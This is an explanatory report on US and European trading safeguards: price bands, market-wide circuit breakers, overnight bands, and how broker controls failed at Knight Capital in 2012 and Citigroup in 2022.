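About 43 pauses a day is a small number for a market of nearly 10,800 securities, and the pauses are concentrated in smaller companies. Tier 2 company shares priced at $3.00 or more accounted for roughly 65% of pauses in 2025, while the thousand or so companies in Tier 1 together had fewer than one a day. Trading is especially unsettled just after the open. About 17% of pauses began in the first 15 minutes, less than 4% of the trading day.

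Nearly nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. Buyers may usually have turned up within 15 seconds, as the exchanges had hoped, but a limit state also ends if sellers cancel their offers, and the committee's totals do not separate the two.

The committee, made up of one representative from each exchange and one from FINRA, concluded that the bands did not need recalibrating. It was assessing its members' own system, and it relied mainly on counting events. Researchers cannot tell from those counts whether pauses help, because they would also need to know how prices would have behaved without the bands.

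### August 24, 2015: pauses that spread

The system's hardest test came on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower after falls at home and abroad. The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses, according to an SEC staff report described in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs. These pauses affected 327 products, an average of more than three each.

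An ETF's price should stay close to the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs can profit from any gap. That morning, however, some ETFs traded at "sharp discounts" to the value of their holdings, according to SEC chair Mary Jo White in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*. Anyone who sold at those prices received much less than the underlying shares were worth.

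One cause was that safeguards against a disorderly sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by ETFs from starting to trade when the NYSE opened. This made the funds hard to value and, as in the Flash Crash, hard to hedge. The Managed Funds Association had warned of something similar in 2011. It predicted that limit states and pauses in individual shares would make dealers widen their quotes for the ETFs that held those shares, which might push the ETFs into limit states too.

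Delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a large ETF that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, and all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading volume and a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. This is consistent with investors rushing to sell the whole market through ETFs just as dealers stepped back, much as they had on May 6, 2010. The damage was again uneven, since about 80% of exchange-traded products never paused.

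The bands could also slow the recovery, because they are set around recent trading prices, even if those prices are wrong. Suppose an ETF's holdings were worth $25 a share but it opened at $20. In 2015 the plan still doubled the bands for the first 15 minutes, so a fund whose bands were normally 5% would have had an upper limit of $22. Buyers could bid the price up to $22, but then a limit state would begin, and after 15 seconds a trading pause might stop them from pushing the price closer to $25.

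The exchanges responded by changing how paused stocks reopen. Under the original plan, the listing exchange's reopening price set the new bands only if it came within ten minutes of the start of the pause. If the exchange took longer, other venues could start trading without an auction price to guide them. The exchanges proposed a fix in September 2016, and the SEC approved it the following January in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). A pause now lasts until the listing exchange reports either a reopening price or a technical fault that prevents it from reopening, and no venue may resume trading without bands. The current plan also no longer doubles the bands at the open.

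These changes make reopening rely more on a single auction. If the auction takes longer than five minutes to find a price, investors wait longer, but they are less likely to trade when different venues have restarted on different terms.

### June 3, 2024: faulty bands

On June 3, 2024, the fault was in the limit up-limit down system itself. The processor for NYSE-listed stocks published faulty price bands, and dozens of stocks paused. Market data showed the Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, down about 99% from more than $600,000 each, though nothing had happened to the company. The NYSE cancelled the erroneous Berkshire trades.

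LULD gives every venue the same bands for a stock, so an error in the bands reaches all of them. The plan lets a venue calculate its own bands if the processor has not yet sent any, but this does not help when the bands arrive on time and are wrong. Someone then has to notice that the bands themselves are causing the problem.

### Fixed bands for overnight trading

For years the bands applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The exchanges were closed at night, though some private trading platforms stayed open and set their own limits. When several exchanges got permission to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, they needed a rule for the thinner overnight market. The SEC approved one on August 5, 2026, in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

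The listing exchange calculates overnight bands once, before the session opens at 9:00 p.m., and they stay fixed until 4:00 a.m. They use two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If the $25.00 stock closes at that price and slips to $24.00 in evening trading, its overnight bands are $19.20 and $30.00. The second reference price matters because companies often publish their results after the close.

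| | Regular hours | Overnight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference price | Mean of the past five minutes | Closing price and last sale as of 7:45 p.m. |
| Usual width | 5% or 10% above $3.00 | 20%, subject to a minimum in dollars |
| When the price reaches a band | Limit state, then a pause after 15 seconds | Trading continues inside the bands |
| Who can stop the stock | The listing exchange, which must pause it when the countdown ends | The listing exchange, at its discretion |
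| When trading resumes | After an auction, usually in about five minutes | Not before 4:00 a.m. |

These bands limit how far a price can move, whereas the daytime bands limit how fast it can move. A slow slide in the $25.00 stock would be stopped at the $19.20 floor, but a sudden drop to $19.50 would be allowed. This suits a market where the main worry is a stray order meeting an almost empty order book.

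The minimum band width weakens the protection for low-priced stocks. For any stock that closes at $1.00 or more, each band must be at least $3.00 from its reference price. The exchanges added this rule so that low-priced stocks would not have bands only a few cents wide. A stock with both reference prices at $10.00 therefore has bands at $7.00 and $13.00, or 30% either way. At $2.00, the upper band is $5.00 and there is no lower band, since it would be below zero.

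The overnight system has no automatic pause because the exchanges doubted that enough traders would be awake to make a reopening auction work. Officials at the listing exchange can instead declare a regulatory halt, for example if orders keep arriving outside the bands. They have to weigh the circumstances themselves, so people have a larger role overnight than during the day. However, they cannot reopen a halted stock until the overnight session ends, even if they discover after ten minutes that it was a false alarm.

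The exchanges expect the bands to affect trading only rarely. They studied Blue Ocean, the largest private overnight platform, which already rejected orders more than 20% from a fixed price. Rejected orders left no trades to count, so the exchanges looked for trades at least 18% from that price as a rough substitute. On an average day, such trades occurred in no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other stocks. This is encouraging, but the data come from a small market before the exchanges entered it.

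Overnight trading on the exchanges began on schedule at 9:00 p.m. on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026). Under the plan, the bands were expected to start on the same date, subject to changes in the processors' systems. They likely did, but this is unconfirmed because first-day coverage does not mention them.

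Randall (2026), in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*, reports that the new session accepts only limit orders, which is another safeguard against the kind of order that sold shares for a cent in 2010. The session may need this protection because overnight spreads for S&P 500 stocks have been about 3.1 times as wide as daytime spreads. Trading between 8:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m. made up only 0.8% of the value of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026, although that was about double the level of a year earlier.

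The fixed bands are meant to be temporary. The exchanges plan to study the first months of trading and propose a replacement in time for the last quarter of 2027. They expect the replacement to use moving bands, calculated by the processors and perhaps narrower than 20%, which would bring the overnight system closer to the daytime one. Until then, stocks have no LULD bands between 4:00 a.m. and the regular opening at 9:30 a.m. The exchanges left this gap deliberately so that prices could respond freely to the news many companies release in those hours.

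## Halting the whole market: the revised 7%, 13% and 20% thresholds

On May 31, 2012, the SEC approved both the limit up-limit down system, which sets price bands for individual stocks, and new thresholds for halting every US stock at once. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the loss reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

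The 1998 thresholds had let trading continue throughout the Flash Crash, which led the exchanges and FINRA to review them. Their proposals, which the SEC (2011) announced that September, changed almost every part of the rule:

| | 1998 rule | 2012 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index | Dow (30 companies) | S&P 500 |
| Thresholds | 10%, 20% and 30% | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Trigger levels recalculated | Every quarter | Every day |
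| Length of a temporary halt | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Last time for a halt at the lowest threshold | 2:30 p.m. | 3:25 p.m. |
| Fall that closes the market for the day | 30%, or 20% after 2:00 p.m. | 20% |

### Why the exchanges changed each part

The S&P 500 covers far more companies than the Dow. It is also what E-mini futures and the SPY fund track, so stock and futures exchanges can coordinate their halts using the same index.

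Daily recalculation fixed a smaller version of the problem with the original thresholds. Under the 1998 rule, the exchanges converted the percentages into points once a quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. If that average was 10,000, the 10% trigger was a fall of 1,000 points. If the Dow then climbed to 12,000, a fall of only 8.3% would reach the trigger.

Shorter halts suit faster markets and can start later in the day. A halt that begins at 3:24 p.m. ends at 3:39, which leaves time to reopen before the 4:00 close. After 3:25, only a 20% fall stops trading, because the SEC wants an orderly close.

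The exchanges arrived at 7% largely by trial and error. In 1997 a halt at 4.5% seemed premature, and in 2010 the market fell 9% without reaching the 10% threshold. The industry decided "in effect, to split the difference", according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges and FINRA set up the group, with advisers from fund managers and trading firms, to study the halts of March 2020.

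The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If trading resumes with the index down 7.5%, it does not stop again until the loss reaches 13%.

### From the index to the halt

Before the market opens, the processor for NYSE-listed stocks calculates the day's three trigger levels. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second. When the index falls to a trigger level, the processor sends an alert, and the listing exchanges send halt messages for each of their stocks. The options exchanges' own rules require them to halt trading too.

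The link to futures was less automatic in 2020. CME did not subscribe to the stock market's data feeds, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard about the halt on a conference call run by the NYSE. Their part in the halt was not an override because they had no decision to make.

After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges begin their reopening auctions. The 2012 rule allowed other venues to restart then too. Many or all have since adopted rules that make them wait for a stock's new price bands, so in practice they wait for its listing exchange.

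### The Flash Crash under the new rule

The S&P 500 closed at about 1,165.9 on May 5, 2010, and fell as low as 1,065.8 the next afternoon, a loss of 8.6%. The 2012 rule would have set the first trigger at:

1,165.9 × 0.93 ≈ 1,084.3

The rule would therefore have halted trading, but only after the index had lost 81.6 of the 100.1 points it lost at its worst, leaving 18.5 points for a halt to prevent. The later cutoff mattered as much as the lower threshold, because the steep fall came after 2:30 p.m.

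The halt would probably have started at about 2:45 or 2:46. A 7% fall in the Dow was about 760 points. The index was down just over 300 points at 2:42 and almost 1,000 by 2:47, according to White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility*. Trading would have resumed just after 3:00.

The halt would have done little for the index, but it would have helped individual stocks a good deal. Nearly all the trades that exchanges later cancelled took place after 2:45. More than a fifth took place between 2:50 and 2:55, when the market would have been shut, and the halt might also have prevented many of those between 2:45 and 2:50.

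The market-wide halt would also have had a drawback, because it would have stopped trading in the E-mini again when prices were already recovering after CME's five-second pause. Nobody can know what price the E-mini would have reopened at. Traders might also have behaved differently if they had known that a halt would be triggered at 1,084.

### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The new thresholds went untested for years. Then the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. The first of these falls also followed a collapse in oil prices. The working group reports these times and losses:

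| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On all four days, the index reached a lower level after the halt than before it. On March 9 it first recovered to a loss of 5.5%, then fell again. On March 16 it came within one percentage point of a second halt.

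Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, each after futures prices had fallen overnight. The March 16 halt came one second after the open, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed their opening auctions. On March 18, the market took more than two hours to fall to the threshold.

Exchange staff anticipated each halt, and the NYSE opened its conference call before the index had fallen 7% and kept it open until every stock was trading again. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly.

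Options and futures did not stop as cleanly. Around 5,000 options trades reached the central data feed after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME took about a minute to stop trading after each trigger. About 4,400 futures and futures options contracts traded during those delays, and CME let all of those trades stand.

### Reopening

Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The stocks reopened fastest on March 18, when all of them had already been trading that day and firms had practiced on three earlier halts.

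The first halt caused some confusion because exchanges had different rules for entering and cancelling orders. For example, three of Cboe's four stock exchanges accepted new orders in all stocks throughout a halt, while the fourth rejected orders in its own listings until five minutes before the halt ended.

Nasdaq had no price collars for its reopening auctions after a market-wide halt, while NYSE Arca and one Cboe exchange used collars and extended an auction if the price was outside them. ETFs that reopened without collars were more likely to hit their price bands and pause again within half an hour. Nasdaq has since added collars.

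People had some influence over reopening prices on the NYSE, where designated market makers run the auctions and trade in them when needed. The NYSE says these market makers took part in 25% more auctions than usual on March 9 and 12, and credits them with steadier prices. But the exchange was promoting its own trading model and used its own measure of volatility, so its figures are weak evidence that people did better than software would have.

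### Futures stuck at their limit

Before each of the three morning halts, the E-mini had fallen 5%, its overnight limit. Traders could still buy and sell at the limit but not below it, so the price no longer showed how far shares were likely to fall at the open.

*Market-wide circuit breakers*, a proposal by the trading firm Optiver, reports that SPY then kept trading before the open, at prices sometimes more than 2% away from those of the futures. Each time the limit lifted, the E-mini dropped to the level SPY had already reached. The limit had delayed the fall in the futures without preventing it, and investors who could trade only futures could not hedge in the meantime.

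CME changed its rules in October 2020 on the advice of an industry task force. The overnight limit for futures is now 7%, the same as the first threshold for stocks. Futures also reopen ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before stocks, to give traders an idea of where share prices should restart.

Optiver wanted a bigger change. It thought a halt right after the opening auction was an unnecessary delay, and proposed measuring falls from the opening price instead of the previous close, with thresholds of perhaps 4%, 8% and 12%. This would have avoided the halt on March 16. But if the market opened 10% down, with the 4% threshold trading would not stop until the total loss reached 13.6%.

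The task force considered other ways to avoid early halts, such as starting the rule at 9:45 a.m. or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. After March 9, several members doubted that a halt so soon after the open made sense, but they changed their minds as the later halts went smoothly. The task force decided to keep the rule simple and to protect investors in what is often the most volatile part of the day. It also noted that the next shock might come right at the open, without an overnight fall in futures beforehand.

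### Did the halts calm the market?

The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence was that quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. Combined trading volume in the opening and reopening auctions was also about the same as in January's opening auctions, which suggests that buyers and sellers had not stayed away.

In the order that made the rule permanent (Federal Register, 2022), the SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence inconclusive on whether they had calmed the market. It reasoned that prices are usually most volatile just after the open, so they might have become calmer without a halt. Three of the halts also came so early that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with what followed. Volatility in certain stocks rose after some of the halts.

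The SEC has the better argument. The four halts occurred within two weeks of the same crisis, and without comparable days on which trading continued, researchers cannot determine what the halts changed.

The working group also saw no sign of a magnet effect, arguing that the index had settled at levels unrelated to the 7% and 13% thresholds. This is weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make prices fall faster as they approached a threshold, and the day's low doesn't show how fast prices fell.

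### What the rule detects

The market-wide rule measures the size of a one-day fall in a single index, so it applies in the same way whether the cause is a pandemic, a war or a runaway program. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. The rule gave them 15 minutes to think, but no software fault had caused the selling, so there was nothing to repair in that time.

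Only four S&P 500 stocks had paused under the single-stock bands before the four market-wide halts, three on March 9 and one on March 18. On August 24, 2015, the bands triggered a wave of pauses, but the S&P 500 did not fall far enough for a market-wide halt. A fault can therefore do serious damage in hundreds of securities without triggering the market-wide rule, and a sudden upward jump in prices cannot trigger it.

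One possible remedy is to halt the whole market when enough individual stocks have paused, an idea the SEC asked about when it approved the 2012 rule. Pauses could also distort the index, as CME had warned when it opposed the price bands. The working group could not test either concern because so few stocks had paused before the March halts.

It considered whether other triggers, including the E-mini and SPY, would work better than the S&P 500. It rejected both because a burst of orders can distort the price of a single product. On December 21, 2020, for example, SPY jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second.

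An index of 500 stocks is harder to distort, but the halts depend on its being calculated correctly. S&P Dow Jones Indices, a private company, calculates it separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London and checks that the results match. In 2021 the index still had no fully independent backup, and the working group called it a single point of failure. The company said it intended to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

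### The permanent rule

The 2012 rule was formally a pilot for almost ten years. The working group recommended making it permanent without changes, and the SEC did so on March 16, 2022. The exchanges had to add several duties first, which the SEC's order in the Federal Register sets out:

- The exchange must take part in every industry-wide test of the halts.
- Designated trading firms must join at least one test a year and report whether their systems could process the halt and restart messages.
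- After any halt, the exchanges and FINRA must send the SEC an analysis within six months.
- They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5%, or when an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt. They have to report to the SEC only if they recommend a change.

These duties give people a regular chance to correct the rule, whereas the exchanges had previously tended to change their thresholds only after a crisis. But the reviews take place after a fall, so whether trading stops during one still depends on the thresholds.

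### Large falls since 2020

The S&P 500 came closest to another halt in April 2025. It fell almost 6% on Friday, April 4, enough to require a review, and closed at 5,074.08. CNBC calculated Monday's 7%, 13% and 20% triggers as 4,718.89, 4,414.45 and 4,059.26.

In June 2026 the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) still listed only the halts of 1997 and March 2020. On November 5, 2026, the US midterm election results set off heavy selling of AI stocks, and the market had its worst day since April 2025. The S&P 500 lost 4.36%, according to Ehsan's *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week Since the April 2025 Tariff Crash* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (2026) puts the day's low at 7,350.35, about 200 points above the 7% trigger at 7,150.42. In South Korea, shares fell more than 8% the next morning and the exchange triggered its tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to Yonhap's *Trading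 of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

US stocks dropped again on November 20. Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026) describes a fall led by AI companies, also well short of the threshold. The most recent market-wide halt in the United States therefore appears to be that of March 18, 2020.

By the end of that Friday the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its record, and some on Wall Street were calling it panic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling' as the AI selloff drags the S&P 500 into a correction*). The losses had built up over several weeks, but the rule counts each day's fall separately. In principle, the index could fall 6.9% a day for five days, about 30% in total, without triggering a halt.

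## Knight Capital and the controls inside trading firms

Price bands and market-wide halts respond to prices, so they may not stop a firm from ruining itself by buying some stocks while selling others. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker and market maker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, accidentally lost more than $460 million this way. One of its programs made millions of trades that no customer had asked for in the first 45 minutes of the trading day. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

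### One server out of eight

Knight's router, called SMARS, split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it could stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function to another part of the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it were turned on, but nobody noticed the fault because the feature was not in use.

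In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new NYSE program for retail investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. An order flagged "yes" would activate the functions for the NYSE program on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

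Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending a group of employees e-mails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". They received 97 before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC thought the e-mails gave Knight a chance to find the fault in time, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

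After the open, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth sent new orders to exchanges without stopping. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Exchanges let most of the trades stand.

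Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. The single-stock pauses introduced in 2010 were meant for moves of that size, but they did not operate in the first 15 minutes of trading. They also could not have stopped Knight from trading stocks whose prices had moved less.

### A repair that made things worse

Senior staff could see at the open that something was wrong because large positions were building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

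Knight's main monitoring tool did not help much. It showed positions after the trades happened, sent no automatic alerts, and did not display the limits, so an employee had to remember an account's limit to know whether the firm had exceeded it. It also fell behind when volume was heavy, and some of its reports that morning were inaccurate.

Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

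Removing the new code spread the fault to those seven servers. Customers' orders still carried the reused flag, which now started Power Peg there as well, so more orders set off the same endless trading. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults, and this fault was connected to the latest change.

Knight owned the router and eventually stopped it, so its staff had the power to override it all along. They had neither a diagnosis nor an instruction to disconnect the router first and diagnose the fault later. The router usually handled at least 1% of all US share trading, and most of its orders that morning may have been fine, so disconnecting it would have disrupted legitimate trading. This may be why staff preferred a repair to a shutdown, even though only the repair required them to understand the fault.

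### Two and a half million dollars a second

Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales added up to about $6.65 billion, and they built up over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At this pace, the router would have passed the 33 Account's $2 million limit on total positions in about one second. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders, so passing it did not stop the router.

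The pace was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty. But even at an eighth of the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in under seven seconds. Knight's final loss was about 7% of its positions. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, and the positions had grown steadily, an earlier stop would have had roughly these results:

| Trading stopped after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
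| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Only an automatic stop could have kept Knight's loss trivial, but a person who disconnected the router after five minutes would still have saved the firm about $400 million. This is a strong argument for instructing staff to disconnect the router in such cases, even when machines are far faster than they are.

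Knight already used automatic stops elsewhere, in a trading group whose strategies shut down when their losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. On August 1, its losses averaged about $7.5 million every 44 seconds.

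### The rule Knight broke was already in force

Accounts of trading controls often present them as responses to the Flash Crash and Knight together, but several of the most important ones came before Knight's failure, and the SEC proposed one of them before the Flash Crash:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 2010 | The SEC proposes the Market Access Rule |
| May 6, 2010 | Flash Crash |
| November 3, 2010 | The SEC adopts the Market Access Rule |
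| July 14, 2011 | Most of the rule takes effect for brokers trading shares |
| November 30, 2011 | The rule's credit and capital limits take effect |
| May 31, 2012 | The SEC approves LULD and the new market-wide thresholds |
| August 1, 2012 | Knight Capital fails |
| March 1, 2014 | Nasdaq's kill switch becomes available |
| November 19, 2014 | The SEC adopts Regulation SCI |

The Market Access Rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or another trading venue. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, identifies "naked" access as the main concern. Some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity without passing orders through the broker's systems. The broker was legally responsible for those orders but might not know about them or be able to stop them.

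The SEC published an example of this danger 21 months before Knight's router ran for 45 minutes. In the example, a runaway algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes before someone notices.

The rule ended naked access by requiring the broker to run automatic checks on every order before it leaves the firm. The checks must be "reasonably designed" to block:

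- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit chosen in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders;
- orders that break rules that apply before a trade, such as those on trading halts and short sales;
- orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade;
- orders from people without permission to use the system.

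Someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2.00 might by mistake type an order for 2 shares at $2,000. A check against the current market price would catch this. Each check uses a pre-set rule to stop a single order, and a broker's capital limit also limits the damage for the whole firm.

Surveillance staff must also receive reports of trades immediately, and the broker must control the checks itself, with limited exceptions for other registered brokers. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. But each broker chooses its own limits, and the rule doesn't set a maximum loss or specify when to disconnect a faulty system.

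The credit and capital limits had been binding for eight months when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, but its assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which can't reveal a missing control. Knight did not check that the orders leaving its router, the last point before the market, matched the orders entering it.

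Knight had a price check, which limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best quote. The check did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open for the opening auction, such as the 212 that reached the faulty code.

The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It mistakenly said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the chief executive and eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements believed that the firm did comply.

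Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, announced in October 2013 (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so the case showed brokers how the regulator interpreted it. Under that interpretation, a broker's duties included checking new code, retesting old code and giving staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

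### Kill switches at the exchanges

A kill switch cuts a firm or system off from the market and cancels its open orders. The idea gained support after Knight's failure. In September 2012 the main US exchange groups said they would be ready to monitor members for unusually heavy trading and introduce kill switches, and the SEC discussed the idea with the industry at a roundtable in October, as Markets Media reported.

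A year later, the exchanges had still not finished their kill-switch rules. After a technical fault interrupted trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks on August 22, 2013, SEC chair Mary Jo White called the exchanges' leaders to a meeting. The rules were among the measures the exchanges were to deliver, according to the SEC (2013).

The version in Nasdaq's *A Proposed Rule Change to Add a Risk Management Tool* (2014) works as follows:

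1. A trading firm chooses a limit for its trading on Nasdaq that day.
2. The firm receives e-mails when its completed trades reach 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit.
3. If the firm passes the limit, Nasdaq's software blocks its new orders and cancels its open ones, apart from some orders already committed to an auction.
4. The firm must contact Nasdaq's staff and explain what happened and why it is safe to resume. The staff then reconnect it.

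Nasdaq's kill switch triggers automatically at a pre-set number, although its name suggests that someone presses a button in an emergency. People have more say over the restart. A paused stock usually reopens after about five minutes, but a firm that trips the switch stays disconnected until one person has given another an explanation.

The switch is optional, and a firm that uses it can raise its limit during the day. It covers only orders on Nasdaq, so a faulty router could keep trading on every other venue. It would have stopped Knight only if Knight had set a low enough limit.

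It also depends on how Nasdaq measures exposure. The limit applies to a firm's "net notional risk exposure", where notional means the value of the shares involved. If purchases and short sales cancel out in that figure, as the word "net" suggests, Knight's final exposure was only about $350 million:

$3.5 billion − $3.15 billion = $350 million

If Knight had sent all its orders to Nasdaq with a limit of $100 million, and its positions had grown at a steady pace, its total positions would have passed the limit after 41 seconds, but its net exposure would have taken almost 13 minutes to do so. A net limit therefore works well when a program only buys or only sells, but poorly when it does both. Nasdaq proposed further optional settings for the switch in 2020.

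### Regulation SCI and the European duties

The SEC's other response was Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), adopted to make market technology less likely to fail and quicker to recover (SEC, 2014). It requires the organisations it covers to have policies for designing, testing, maintaining and monitoring their most important systems.

WilmerHale observed that several of Knight's failings, such as the unchecked installation and the untested old code, resembled the problems that Regulation SCI was meant to address. But the regulation initially covered only about 44 organisations, mainly exchanges and some large private trading venues. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the SEC chose not to extend it to brokers in general, so it did not apply to an ordinary broker's order router.

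White asked SEC staff to consider whether a similar framework should cover other firms, which could include more than 4,400 brokers (Gibson Dunn, 2014). The SEC proposed a wider version in April 2023 but withdrew it in June 2025 (LexBlog, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*, 2025). The main US rule for a broker's own trading systems is therefore still the one that Knight broke.

The European Union put more detailed duties on trading firms through MiFID II, a set of financial market rules that has applied since January 2018. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, summarises them in an annex to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading business. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. It also has to:

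- check the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages its systems send, before they reach the market;
- watch its trading in real time for signs of disorder;
- test new systems fully and get a designated senior manager's approval before using them;
- assess its own systems every year, including how they perform under stress.

Two of these duties closely fit what went wrong at Knight. Requiring a manager's approval might have led someone to check the eighth server, and a kill function would have given staff a quick way to cancel the router's orders. Firms must have a kill function, whereas Nasdaq's kill switch is optional. Staff can use the function on their own judgement, without waiting for a limit to trigger it. It comes closer to an override than any other control described so far, but it reaches only one firm's orders and helps only if someone notices in time that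 it is needed.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had one box for the value of the order and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

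Another field on the screen should have revealed the mistake. It was meant to show the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, 65 of the warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once, without having to read them.

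One of those soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million and should have been the most useful warning. Because price data was missing, the warning showed only that the software could not find the basket's value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion.

The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
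| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped by hard blocks before reaching the trading algorithm | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10. This was 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of large European companies outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

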